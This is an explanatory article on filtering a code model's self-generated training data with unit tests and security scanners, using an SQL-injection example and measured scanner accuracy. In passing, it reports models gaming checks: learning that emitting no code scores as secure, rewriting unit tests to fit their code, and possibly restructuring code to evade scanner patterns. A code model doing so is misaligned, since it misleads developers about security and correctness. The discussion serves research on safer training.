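# Security scanners as a filter on a code model's own training data

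## Retraining a code model on its own passing solutions, and what unit tests miss

A code model is a language model trained to write computer programs. Developers usually train it first on a very large body of code that people wrote, then on a smaller, cleaner set of examples. Some of those examples can come from the model itself. In self-training, the model writes many programs, a filter removes the bad ones, and the developer retrains the same model on the rest. The filter usually consists of unit tests, short scripts that run a program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs.

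A program can pass all its unit tests and still let an attacker read or destroy the data it handles. Some developers therefore add a second filter, a security scanner that checks the source code for known kinds of weakness. Whether the retrained model then writes safer code depends on how often the scanner is right about model-written programs and on which programs passed the tests.

### The self-training loop

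*GiFT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer starts with a set of task descriptions, each with its own test cases, and has the model write several candidate programs for each description. The developer runs the tests, discards every program that fails one, and fine-tunes the model on the rest, which means training it further so that it becomes more likely to write those programs for those descriptions. The updated model then writes the next round of candidates, and the process repeats until scores level off or start to fall. In their baseline runs, Li and colleagues drew 60 programs per description, selected 8 for training and did three rounds, on two open models of about 7 billion parameters each.

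Rejection sampling means drawing several solutions per task and keeping only those that pass a check. A test gate is a filter that keeps a program only if it passes the task's functional unit tests.

The method's main attraction is its low cost. Writing and checking good training examples by hand is expensive, and the other cheap option, training on a stronger model's outputs, requires access to such a model, as Li and colleagues point out. Tests can check a model's own solutions automatically, but the model must already solve some of the problems. In *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on training models to write less common programming languages, the small open model Qwen 3 4B solved competitive-programming problems in Fortran in 0.09% of attempts, leaving 158 usable programs out of about 175,000.

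Repeated retraining does not guarantee improvement either. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained several code models over multiple rounds, some without any filter and some with filters such as compilation checks, and every variant fell below its own starting point. Compilation is a weaker check than a unit test, so the result does not carry over directly to filtering by tests, but it suggests that the filter's quality matters. One recent response is to write harder tests. *ACE* (2026) pairs the model that writes solutions with an adversary that writes tests meant to expose their weaknesses, but it still selects training code solely by what happens when the programs run.

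### One function in two versions

Take a task that could appear in any such seed set: write a function that looks up a user by name in a database. One natural answer builds the query, in the database language SQL, by joining strings:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

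Suppose the test database holds two users, alice with number 1 and bob with number 2. Three reasonable unit tests look up each of them and then someone who is not there:

```python
assert find_user(cursor, "alice") == [(1, "alice")]
assert find_user(cursor, "bob") == [(2, "bob")]
assert find_user(cursor, "carol") == []
```

The function passes all three. Now let an attacker type `' OR '1'='1` into the search box that supplies the name. The input is a stock example, and it appears in Semgrep's *sql injection*, a guide from the company behind one of the scanners described below. The joined query becomes:

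```sql
SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the input closes the string that the function opened, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the function returns the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection. If the database connection accepts several commands in one call, a similar input could delete the table.

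The standard repair is a parameterized query:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

This version sends the query and the value to the database separately. The question mark is a placeholder for the value, which the database treats as data, including any quotation marks. The same three tests pass. The attack string now matches no user, so the function returns an empty list.

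A fourth test, a search for `O'Brien`, would have distinguished the two functions. The apostrophe makes the joined query invalid SQL, so the first function crashes while the second works. But someone has to think of that test, and many flaws don't show up with any everyday input. A function that doesn't check who may read a record works correctly for every user who is entitled to read it. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separates security correctness from functional correctness, which is whether a program gives the intended output for each input. Models learn from public code that contains both secure and insecure practices, and the flaws they reproduce are often in programs that work.

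### Why the test gate reinforces the commoner version

Both versions of `find_user` get the same verdict from the tests, and Song and colleagues supply a formula from which the consequence follows exactly. Write p(c | x) for the probability that the current model answers task x with program c, and r(x, c) for the probability that the filter accepts that program. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

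q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the share of all the model's answers to x that the filter accepts. For both versions r equals 1. Divide the q of one by the q of the other and Z cancels as well, which leaves the ratio of their p values. The training set therefore contains vulnerable and safe solutions in the same proportion in which the model wrote them.

Suppose a model writes 100 candidate programs for the task, of which 70 join strings and are vulnerable, 20 use a placeholder and are safe, and 10 don't work. The unit tests remove only the 10 that don't work, so the vulnerable share rises from 70% of what the model wrote to 78% of what it trains on, while the safe share rises from 20% to 22%. If fine-tuning reproduces that mix, the model becomes better at the task but also more likely to write an injectable query.

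In this idealized form, the ratio stays at 3.5 to 1 however many rounds follow. In practice, retraining probably changes it. Li and colleagues note that a model's correct solutions to a task follow a long-tailed distribution, so a few common solutions dominate the training set, and repeated rounds concentrate the model's output further. To counter this, they give rarer solutions more weight during selection. For `find_user`, that would make a model safer if it seldom uses placeholders and less safe if it seldom joins strings, because a solution's rarity doesn't indicate whether it is safe.

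Filtering by unit tests can even raise the ratio of unsafe to safe solutions. Placeholder syntax differs between database libraries (`?` in one, `%s` in another), so a model attempting the safe version can use the wrong symbol and fail, whereas a query built by joining strings works almost anywhere. If 5 of the 20 safe attempts failed this way, the ratio among passing solutions would rise to 4.7 to 1.

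### Terms for a second filter

A static analyzer, or scanner, is a program that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. It reports each finding as an alert, tied to a rule and a line of code. A scanner gate keeps a program only if the scanner raises no alert above a set severity.

An alert on the first version of `find_user` would point to the line that joins the strings or the line that executes the query, and it would carry the label CWE-89. That is the entry for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software weakness that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

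Imagine an imperfect scanner at work on the 90 programs that passed the tests, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined strings (vulnerable) | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Placeholder (safe) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 90 |

- The base rate is the share of programs that are vulnerable before any scanner filtering: 70 of 90, or 78%.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the scanner flags: 35 of 70, or 50%.
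- Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable: 35 of 40, or 87.5%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe programs that the scanner flags: 5 of 20, or 25%.

The false-positive rate is the share of safe programs that are flagged, and it is easily confused with one minus precision, which is the share of flagged programs that are safe. Here the false-positive rate is 25% and one minus precision is 12.5%. Precision is also hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of all programs that are vulnerable, here 78%. A scanner that flagged programs by tossing a coin would flag about 35 of the vulnerable ones and 10 of the safe ones, so its precision would also be 78%, even though its alerts would carry no information.

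### How three scanners treat the two versions

Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, converts a program into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements and expressions, and runs security rules over the tree (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*). The relevant rule, *B608*, flags any string that resembles SQL and is used to build another string with `+`, `%` or Python's other formatting methods. It would flag the first version of `find_user` but not the second. The alert would have medium severity but low confidence, because the function builds the query on one line and executes it on the next. If the function joined the strings inside the call to `execute`, the confidence would be medium. A filter that counts only alerts of at least medium confidence, the setting that Lunghi and colleagues chose for Bandit, would therefore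 keep the first version and reject a one-line equivalent. Newer versions of *B608* also flag queries built with `str.replace`, always at low confidence, since legitimate uses are common. The rule does not check where the joined value comes from, so it would also flag a query joined with a table name fixed in the program itself.

Semgrep compares source code with patterns that themselves look like code. In Semgrep's *Pattern syntax*, a name with a dollar sign stands for an unknown piece of code, and three dots stand for any sequence of items. One rule for SQL queries, reproduced in mcp-server-semgrep's *sqlalchemy-execute-raw-query*, includes a pattern that amounts to this:

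```
$QUERY = $SQL + ...
...
$CONNECTION.execute($QUERY, ...)
```

The first version matches the pattern, with `query` as `$QUERY` and `cursor` as `$CONNECTION`. The resulting alert has the severity "error", although the rule's confidence rating is low. The second version joins no strings, so it doesn't match. Where `name` comes from again makes no difference. The pattern requires the execution to follow the joining, and it would miss a program in which one function builds the query and another runs it. Semgrep offers a larger set of SQL injection rules for such cases, and some of them follow data through more complex paths.

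According to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, its scanner CodeQL first extracts a relational representation of each source file into a database and then runs queries on it. Most of the security queries perform taint analysis, which GitHub calls taint tracking. They trace untrusted input from its starting point (the source) to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation (the sink) unchecked.

CodeQL would most likely raise no alert for either version of `find_user` by itself. The call to `execute` looks like a sink, but `name` is only a parameter, and nothing in the code shows that an outsider controls it. By default, CodeQL usually treats only remote data, such as the contents of a web request, as untrusted, according to the software consultancy Tweag (2025). A developer reported a related case in GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, in which Bandit had flagged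 a function that assembled a query and CodeQL had not. The reply was that the function in isolation was completely safe for CodeQL's purposes, because a vulnerability would require user-controlled data to enter the string and the string to reach a place that executes it.

GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for the query that covers CWE-89 in Python, shows the same string building inside a web application, where a request handler takes a username from the URL and inserts it into a SQL query. GitHub marks the version with string formatting as bad and the parameterized one as good, and assigns the weakness a security severity of 8.8. Many training tasks, however, call for a stand-alone function that handles no web requests, and on those GitHub's scanner may well raise the fewest alerts of the three, even though its analysis is the most thorough.

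### How much working code is insecure

Counting insecure programs requires a judge of security other than the scanner that does the filtering. BaxBench, a benchmark of server applications, runs functional tests on each application and then tests its security by trying exploits against the running server. Lunghi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a current open-weight model, write applications for 84 of the benchmark's Python tasks, three times each. A filter based only on functional tests would have admitted the 166 applications that passed them all to the training set, but at least one exploit succeeded against 41.0% of those applications.

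That rate was measured on internet-facing programs, using tasks chosen to bring out security flaws, so ordinary code may do better. The rate could also be too low for the applications it covers, since a server that survives the benchmark's exploits may still be vulnerable to others. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, reports a similar rate from earlier results on the same benchmark, where exploits succeeded against around half of the correct programs.

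## How a security scanner is added to the filter

The purpose of a scanner gate is to remove working but vulnerable programs before the model trains on them. One round of self-training with both gates has six steps:

1. The current model writes several programs for each task.
2. The developer runs each program's unit tests and discards every program that fails one.
3. A static analyzer scans the survivors, and the pipeline records the rule, line and severity of each alert.
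4. The pipeline accepts every program with no alert at or above a chosen severity. It drops each flagged program, or has the model repair it and sends the result back to step 2, or pairs it with a clean program for the same task.
5. The pipeline removes near-copies among the accepted programs.
6. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest, and the updated model starts the next round.

If the developer simply drops flagged programs, steps 2 and 3 can run in either order, since a program has to pass both, but testing first means fewer scans. Scanning without testing would be a mistake, because a program that does nothing raises no alerts. For this reason, Lunghi and colleagues, who ran several scanner-based repair methods, had to discard candidates that didn't parse. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *PurpCode*, a method for training models to write safer Python.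 When they used a scanner to assign rewards, models learned that writing no code always counted as secure.

Deduplication comes after the scan because removing near-copies first might discard the safe version of a function and keep the injectable one. The two versions of `find_user`, for example, differ by little more than the line that builds the query, so a fuzzy text comparison could treat them as copies.

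The choice of tasks also matters, because a scanner has almost nothing to remove if the tasks rarely lead to vulnerable code. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, found that only about 0.7% of a standard set of programming instructions could trigger a weakness from the CWE catalogue. Cross-site scripting, for instance, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people open, can arise only if the task involves a web page. Xu and colleagues therefore had a general-purpose model write new tasks around particular weaknesses, for about 5 US dollars per weakness, and these triggered 25 times as much vulnerable code.

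### Drop, repair or pair

Dropping flagged programs is the simplest option because it requires no further work from the model. But it can remove the tasks where the model most needs correction. If the scanner flags every working program the model wrote for a task, that task disappears from the training set, and the model gets no example of how to do it safely.

Meta ran into a similar problem with a different filter. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it had earlier versions of the model score code for correctness and style, and kept only samples with a perfect score. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that relying strictly on machine-written unit tests can also tilt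 the training data toward simpler problems, and that 49% of the programs that failed those tests passed tests written by junior experts. A scanner adds its own mistakes to those of the tests.

Repairing flagged programs keeps hard tasks in the training set. In *PROSEC*, the model receives its own flagged program and the weakness the analyzer identified, then writes several corrected versions. The pipeline keeps the versions that the analyzer does not flag. This works because, as Xu and colleagues observed, a model can often fix an insecure program, even one it just wrote, once it has a description of the flaw.

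The extra attempts take computing time. Lunghi and colleagues tested FDSP, a repair loop that turns Bandit's reports into candidate fixes, and found that it used 1.9 to 9.8 times as many output tokens (the units in which models produce text) as plain generation. Repairs also break programs. When they ran the loop with Semgrep on a 14-billion-parameter model, on tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions, the share of flagged programs fell from 74.0% to 1.4%. But 52.0% of the programs ended up unflagged and broken, while 46.6% worked and raised no alert. A pipeline that rescanned its repairs without retesting them would have accepted both groups.

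Some repairs fail because the alert conflicts with the task. BaxBench requires each server to listen on 0.0.0.0 so that it can be reached from outside its container, and one Semgrep rule flags that setting. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the alert to their models during generation, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although they were prompted to put the task first. Retesting would catch the broken servers, but the correct originals would still fail the scan, so the developer has to remove the rule.

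*PROSEC* checks its repairs for syntax errors, suspiciously short programs and phrases such as "remain unchanged", which models write when they skip part of the code. These checks catch truncated repairs, but they don't establish that a program still works as intended. *Secure-Instruct* (2025), a pipeline that has other models write the training data, scans once to confirm that a program is vulnerable and again to confirm that the repair is clean. Because so many programs failed one of these scans, the pipeline also prompts models for secure code directly.

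Pairing uses the flagged program instead of discarding it. A preference pair consists of one task and two answers, with one answer marked as better, and training on such pairs makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In *PROSEC* the better answer is the repaired program and the worse one is the flagged original. For a task x, a preferred program w and a rejected program l, Xu and colleagues minimize

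loss = −log σ( (β/|w|) · log p(w | x) − (β/|l|) · log p(l | x) − γ )

averaged over all pairs. Here p is again the probability that the model gives to a program, |w| and |l| are the programs' lengths in tokens, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and γ are constants that the developer sets. Dividing by length turns each logarithm into an average per token, so the longer program is not at a disadvantage. The loss falls as the model's preference for w over l grows.

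Only the difference between the two programs counts, so the model learns whatever distinguishes them. This makes a false alarm more harmful than it would be if flagged programs were dropped. It marks a safe program as the worse of the two, which trains the model to avoid it, while dropping the program would only waste one example.

Xu and colleagues found that a model trained only on security pairs, even correct ones, may start adding the same protective calls everywhere, including to programs that just print text on a command line. They added companion pairs in which the task is ordinary and the ordinary program is preferred over the security-hardened one. The model scored 15.3% on general programming problems with a tenth of the available companion pairs, and 42.1% with three tenths.

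### Choosing the rules and the threshold

A scanner's rule set determines what the gate treats as insecure, and many rule sets contain more than security rules. *Just another copy and paste* (2024), which compared ChatGPT's code with answers from the forum Stack Overflow, ran 234 CodeQL queries on each Java snippet, from a suite that covers both security and code quality. That breadth is suitable for a survey, but a gate using the same suite could reject a secure program for poor code quality. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023), which used CodeQL on software for embedded devices, excluded queries that flag poorly documented functions or the use of `goto`, because these concern readability.

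Even rules that carry a CWE number vary in how directly they relate to attacks. The most common weaknesses in the code that Liu and colleagues collected for *PurpCode* included operating-system command injection, which can give an attacker control of the machine, and failure to close a file after an error, which usually can't. The filter treats the two alike unless its severity threshold separates them.

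A narrow rule set, by contrast, can miss weaknesses. CodeGuru, the Amazon scanner that *PurpCode* uses, has 131 documented detectors for Python, while MITRE's catalogue has 943 entries. Developers can write extra rules. The researchers in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) wrote custom scripts to find weaknesses that CodeQL's default queries had not reported. They also inspected every program by hand, which is impractical for a training set of a million programs. The rules should stay fixed from round to round, because otherwise a change in alerts might come from an update to the scanner rather than a change in the model. Lunghi and colleagues used a frozen copy of Semgrep's security-audit set, with 225 rules.

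The threshold determines which alerts count. Liu and colleagues count alerts of medium severity or higher. *PROSEC* accepts a program only if the analyzer reports no weaknesses. Severity is how bad a flaw would be if it were real, and confidence is how likely the alert is to be right. Semgrep's rule for SQL queries has low confidence, so a threshold on both severity and confidence may accept the string-joining `find_user`, which a threshold on severity alone rejects.

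A strict threshold also favours short programs. Suppose every hundred lines of secure code have a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. A filter that allows no alerts would reject 5% of secure hundred-line programs but 40% of secure thousand-line ones. If longer programs tend to solve harder tasks, the training set shifts toward easier tasks, as it did at Meta.

### One scanner or two

A pipeline with two scanners can reject a program when either raises an alert. Adding the second scanner can then raise recall and the false-positive rate, but it cannot lower either. How much a second scanner adds depends on how different it is from the first.

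Bandit and Semgrep overlap heavily. Both have rules for the patterns that dominated Lunghi and colleagues' Python benchmarks, such as evaluating text as code, loading data in the unsafe `pickle` format, and running system commands through a shell. On two of the three benchmarks, the scanners flagged the same share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's unguided programs, 90.0% on one and 2.9% on the other. On the third, BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 34.1% and Bandit 0.8%, but Semgrep's most common alert there was about the server address that the tasks required, so adding Semgrep to Bandit on those tasks would mostly have added a bad rule.

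Combining a pattern matcher with a tool that traces data makes more sense in principle. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) used Bandit and CodeQL together to cover more kinds of weakness, though CodeQL requires much heavier tooling.

### Fragments, repositories and patches

Most tasks in a self-training set are to write a single function or a small script. Bandit and Semgrep apply their rules directly to the source file. CodeQL must build a database from the code before it can run a query (GitHub, *Preparing your code for CodeQL analysis*), so nearly all the work of scanning a ten-line function goes into building the database.

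*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested each scanner inside a system that corrects programs while a model is still writing them. Bandit made generation 36% slower, Semgrep made it 288% slower, and CodeQL timed out. Scanning unfinished code is more demanding than scanning finished programs once, so these figures overstate the burden on a training filter, but the scanners would probably rank in the same order.

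Researchers often give a second reason, that CodeQL needs code it can compile. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) says this rules out most isolated functions in vulnerability datasets. The requirement now applies to fewer languages than it used to. According to GitHub's *CodeQL for compiled languages*, CodeQL can create a database for C, C++, C#, Java and Rust without building the program, while Go, Kotlin and Swift still need a build. Python isn't a compiled language, so the requirement doesn't apply to it.

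Missing context is harder to fix, because CodeQL can't determine from a lone function such as `find_user` which inputs come from outsiders. *The Language of Security* (2026), a study of how prompts affect code security, first completed each snippet with the parts it needed to work, then scanned it with CodeQL's default queries. A training pipeline could do the same by wrapping each function in a small web handler that feeds it outside input. But CodeQL would then treat every argument as untrusted, including those that never come from outsiders in real use, and false alarms would probably rise.

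Developers can do the preparation once for many fragments. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), the researchers built one CodeQL database of code from each model they compared, then ran their queries on each database. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) avoided this preparation by using Semgrep to scan an entire training set of small, independent snippets for planted flaws. That paper groups Bandit with CodeQL among tools that often require compilation or type inference, but Bandit needs only a file that parses.

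Scanning whole repositories restores the context but can require a lot of manual work. In *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects*, CodeQL's automatic build failed on 71% of the repositories. The researchers wrote build scripts by hand for 156 of them, which took about 45 to 60 minutes each, or 117 to 156 hours in total. CodeQL's newer mode, which doesn't need a build, should reduce this work for C and C++.

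When a training task asks for a patch to an existing repository, the developer has to decide which alerts count. If all of them count, the filter will reject every candidate because of a single old alert in a file the patch never touches. The developer can instead scan the repository before and after the patch and count only the new alerts. The original needs only one scan for all the candidates, but the pipeline has to match alerts between the two scans even when line numbers have shifted. Counting only new alerts also lets through a patch that makes an old flaw worse, for instance by connecting a vulnerable internal function to a public web page, unless the scanner traces data across files.

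Liu and colleagues encountered a small version of this problem. About 21,000 of their 69,000 security prompts ask the model to edit code that is already vulnerable. Some of these ask only for a partial fix or for the code to be repeated, so the answer can trigger alerts even though the model has added no new harm.

### PurpCode as a worked example

Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois trained their main model, PurpCode-32B, from the open model Qwen2.5-32B in two stages. In the first, a form of self-training, the model being trained writes eight answers to each prompt by default. Automatic checks test the answers, and if any pass, one is added to the training set.

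The first stage draws on about 32,000 prompts. Of these, 12,000 concern secure coding, 8,000 are ordinary programming problems, and the rest are requests for help with cyberattacks or questions about basic security knowledge. To write the secure-coding prompts, Liu and colleagues started from 91,974 collected code snippets and used the 7,288 that static analysis had confirmed as vulnerable. Another model then turned each of these into requests likely to produce similar flaws. Scanners therefore influenced the choice of both tasks and answers, and weaknesses that no detector covered had little chance of affecting either.

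The model has access to the security rules relevant to the prompt while it writes its candidate answers. If a prompt asks for code that loads a file in YAML, a common format for settings, the model should note the danger of unchecked input and use `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`. The fine-tuning example leaves out the supplied rules but keeps the original prompt, a short general reminder about safety and the model's answer, including its reasoning about the rule. The model is therefore trained to recall the specific rule without being given it.

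The security check uses CodeGuru version 0.2.4 at medium severity and above. The correctness check runs the program on test cases that come with the programming problems, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. Each prompt has its own associated checks, which suggests that security prompts get only the security check and programming problems get only the correctness check, whereas the six steps above apply both in sequence. If so, a secure-coding answer that raises no alert could enter the training set without proof that it works.

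The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and is trained toward those that receive higher rewards. The same checks determine the rewards on a larger set of about 143,000 prompts. An answer to a secure-coding prompt gets the full reward only if it contains code and the code passes the checks. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because some prompts deserve refusal and Liu and colleagues consider refusing better than writing vulnerable code.

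Scanning at this scale was slow at first because CodeGuru takes a long time to start, and the initial pipeline restarted it for every answer. If each start took five seconds, 3,000 answers scanned one at a time would need more than four hours of start-up time. Liu and colleagues instead pack many snippets into one request, as if they were files in a single repository, and divide them into batches of similar line counts. CodeGuru then analyzes thousands of snippets in less than a minute while the other checks run in the background.

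Anyone copying the pipeline today may need a different scanner. In *codeguru-security*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, set November 20, 2025 as the end of support for CodeGuru Security. The related product CodeGuru Reviewer has accepted no new repositories since November 7, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon CodeGuru Reviewer availability change*.

### What model developers disclose

Meta's Llama 3 report describes a similar loop but lists no security scanner among its checks. Meta had found that training its largest model on its own output did not help and could even make the model worse, so it added feedback from running the code. The model wrote solutions to about a million programming problems. A parser and a linter checked each solution, and the pipeline ran unit tests that the model wrote for it. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of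 solutions were wrong at first but corrected this way. After a failed test, the model could also change the test to fit the code, so the tests were a weaker check than a fixed set would have been.

A linter is also a static analyzer, but it looks mainly for mistakes and untidy code. Meta's linter caught variables used before they had a value, missing imports, type errors and poor style. The string-joining version of `find_user` has none of these, so a linter with only such rules would accept it. *Infinite-Instruct* (2025) notes that some linters include a few security rules. It also reports that the developers of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open code models, filtered out snippets that failed to parse, which is an even weaker check.

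Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes its CodeShield component, a security scanner that applies Semgrep rules and text patterns to model-written code in eight programming languages. CodeShield checks a finished model's output before anyone runs or ships it, but does not scan training data. The two clearest scanner pipelines above, *PurpCode* and *PROSEC*, come from universities. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so Meta's report on it is weak evidence about current commercial practice, and a developer may well scan its training data without saying so publicly.

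### Four premises behind the scanner gate

The argument that a scanner gate makes a self-trained model safer has four premises:

1. Programs that pass the tests include vulnerable ones. If tests already removed them, the scanner would have nothing to add.
2. The scanner separates vulnerable programs from secure ones. It can make many mistakes, but it has to flag vulnerable programs at a higher rate than secure ones, which means that recall must exceed the false-positive rate. If the two rates are equal, the gate shrinks the training set and leaves its mix unchanged.
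3. The retrained model imitates what the filter kept. Its new programs must become more secure as the training set does, and on the tasks that users bring as well as on the training tasks.
4. The resulting fall is in vulnerabilities and not only in alerts. A model could also lower its alert count by building a query in one function and running it in another, a form that the Semgrep pattern for `find_user` would miss. Telling the two outcomes apart takes an independent oracle, a judge of security other than the scanner used as the filter, such as an exploit run against the finished program. Liu and colleagues report large security gains for PurpCode-32B, but CodeGuru itself graded two of the three code-security tests in their main comparison.

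## How often scanners are right about model-written code

A scanner gate works only if scanners flag vulnerable programs at a higher rate than secure ones. Testing this requires a way to identify vulnerable programs that doesn't depend on the scanners. Two studies of Python code each report enough to calculate recall, precision, base rate and false-positive rate. One had people read the programs, and the other used security tests, live exploits and a language model.

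### 1,080 programs labelled by hand

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks from two public benchmarks. Each task targets one entry in the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. GPT-4o had criticized and revised its own code, because earlier work had found that this technique gave the most secure results. The remaining flaws had survived this review, so they may be harder for a scanner to find than flaws in code the model hasn't reviewed.

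One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and decided whether each contained its task's target weakness. A second reviewer independently labelled 108 of them, one per task. The reviewers, a doctoral student and a master's student, discussed their disagreements, and a faculty expert settled any that remained. Cohen's kappa between the two reviewers was 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is very high, but it covers only those 108 programs, and the other 972 labels depend on one person.

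The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. Against that base rate, the scanners performed as follows:

| | Programs flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20% | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Semgrep | 40% | 52% | 54% | 32% |
| Both scanners agree | 15% | 76% | 30% | 6% |

Firouzi and Ghafari don't report false-positive rates, but these follow from the other figures. With base rate b, recall R and precision P,

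false-positive rate = b · R · (1 − P) / (P · (1 − b))

Multiplying the share of programs that are vulnerable, b, by the scanner's recall, R, gives the share of all programs that it flags correctly. Multiplying that by (1 − P)/P, where P is the scanner's precision, gives the share that it flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − b gives the fraction of secure programs that it flags wrongly. For CodeQL this is 0.39 · 0.34 · 0.33 / (0.67 · 0.61), so it wrongly flags about 11% of secure programs.

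On these programs, an alert is evidence of a vulnerability. CodeQL flags vulnerable programs at about three times the rate of secure ones, and Semgrep at about 1.7 times. But CodeQL misses two thirds of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep misses almost half. Semgrep's rates are close to those of the imaginary scanner in the `find_user` example.

Only about half of the programs that Semgrep flagged were ones the reviewers found vulnerable. Comparing totals would have hidden these errors, because Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs and the reviewers found 39% vulnerable. Many researchers rely on such totals. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine papers on secure code generation from 2025, and eight of them used static analyzers to evaluate the code.

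The study reports that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%, but the recall and precision figures imply about 63% and 68%. Either way, agreement is a poor measure here, because a tool that labeled every program secure would have agreed with the reviewers on 61% of them.

The main limitation is that the reviewers looked only for each task's target weakness. A program they labelled secure against SQL injection could still contain a hard-coded password. The share of programs with any flaw is therefore at least 39% and may be much higher, and nobody knows how many of the other flaws the scanners found. Both scanners often flagged weaknesses other than the target, and the reviewers did not check those alerts. If those alerts were counted as mistakes, the scanners' true precision would be higher than reported.

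### Semgrep and Bandit against tests, exploits and a model judge

Lunghi and colleagues measured Semgrep and Bandit together, counting a program as flagged if either raised an alert. They included only functional programs, the ones that would reach a scanner run after the tests. Three models wrote the programs, without guidance from a scanner, for three benchmarks that judge security differently.

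BaxBench, described earlier, runs exploits against a live server. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with functional tests and separate security tests. A program counts as insecure if it fails a security test. For RiskyPy, which has 73 tasks and no security tests, Lunghi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 decide whether each program contained a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task.

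| Benchmark and model | Functional programs | Base rate | Flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SecEvalPlus** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| **BaxBench** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
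| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 30.8% |
| **RiskyPy** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71.1% |

The last column is again calculated from the others. The counts for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B pool three runs of the same tasks, so they contain fewer independent cases than they appear to.

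On SecEvalPlus, the scanners found very few of the insecure programs. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 215 functional programs that failed a security test, and the scanners flagged 9 of them. Depending on the model, 75% to 83% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 62% to 87% of all functional programs. For both Qwen models, a flagged program was no more likely to be insecure than any other functional program. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, it was slightly more likely, but the scanners flagged only 12 of that model's programs.

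On BaxBench, the scanners flagged 32.4% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's exploitable applications and 35.7% of those that withstood every exploit, so a flagged application was slightly less likely to be exploitable than an unflagged one. Alerts were somewhat informative for Qwen2.5-72B, where the scanners flagged 41.5% of exploitable applications and 30.8% of those that withstood every exploit. The smaller Qwen model produced only 12 working applications, too few to interpret.

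Among the test sets with a usable number of programs, scanners have by far the highest recall on RiskyPy, at 80% to 94%. But they also flag 70% to 86% of its secure programs. The 93.8% recall comes from scanners that flag nine programs in ten, so it is much weaker evidence that they can tell vulnerable code from secure code.

The RiskyPy figures also depend on judging which programs are insecure, and experts disagree about that. To check the model judge, Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, label the same 50 programs. They agreed on 33, for a kappa of only 0.361. One engineer labeled 20 programs insecure, and the other labeled 33 insecure. The judge agreed with each engineer on slightly more than 70% of the programs, more often than they agreed with each other, so it is probably no worse than a single human reviewer. Since the scanners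 flag most RiskyPy programs whatever their quality, a stricter judge would make their precision higher.

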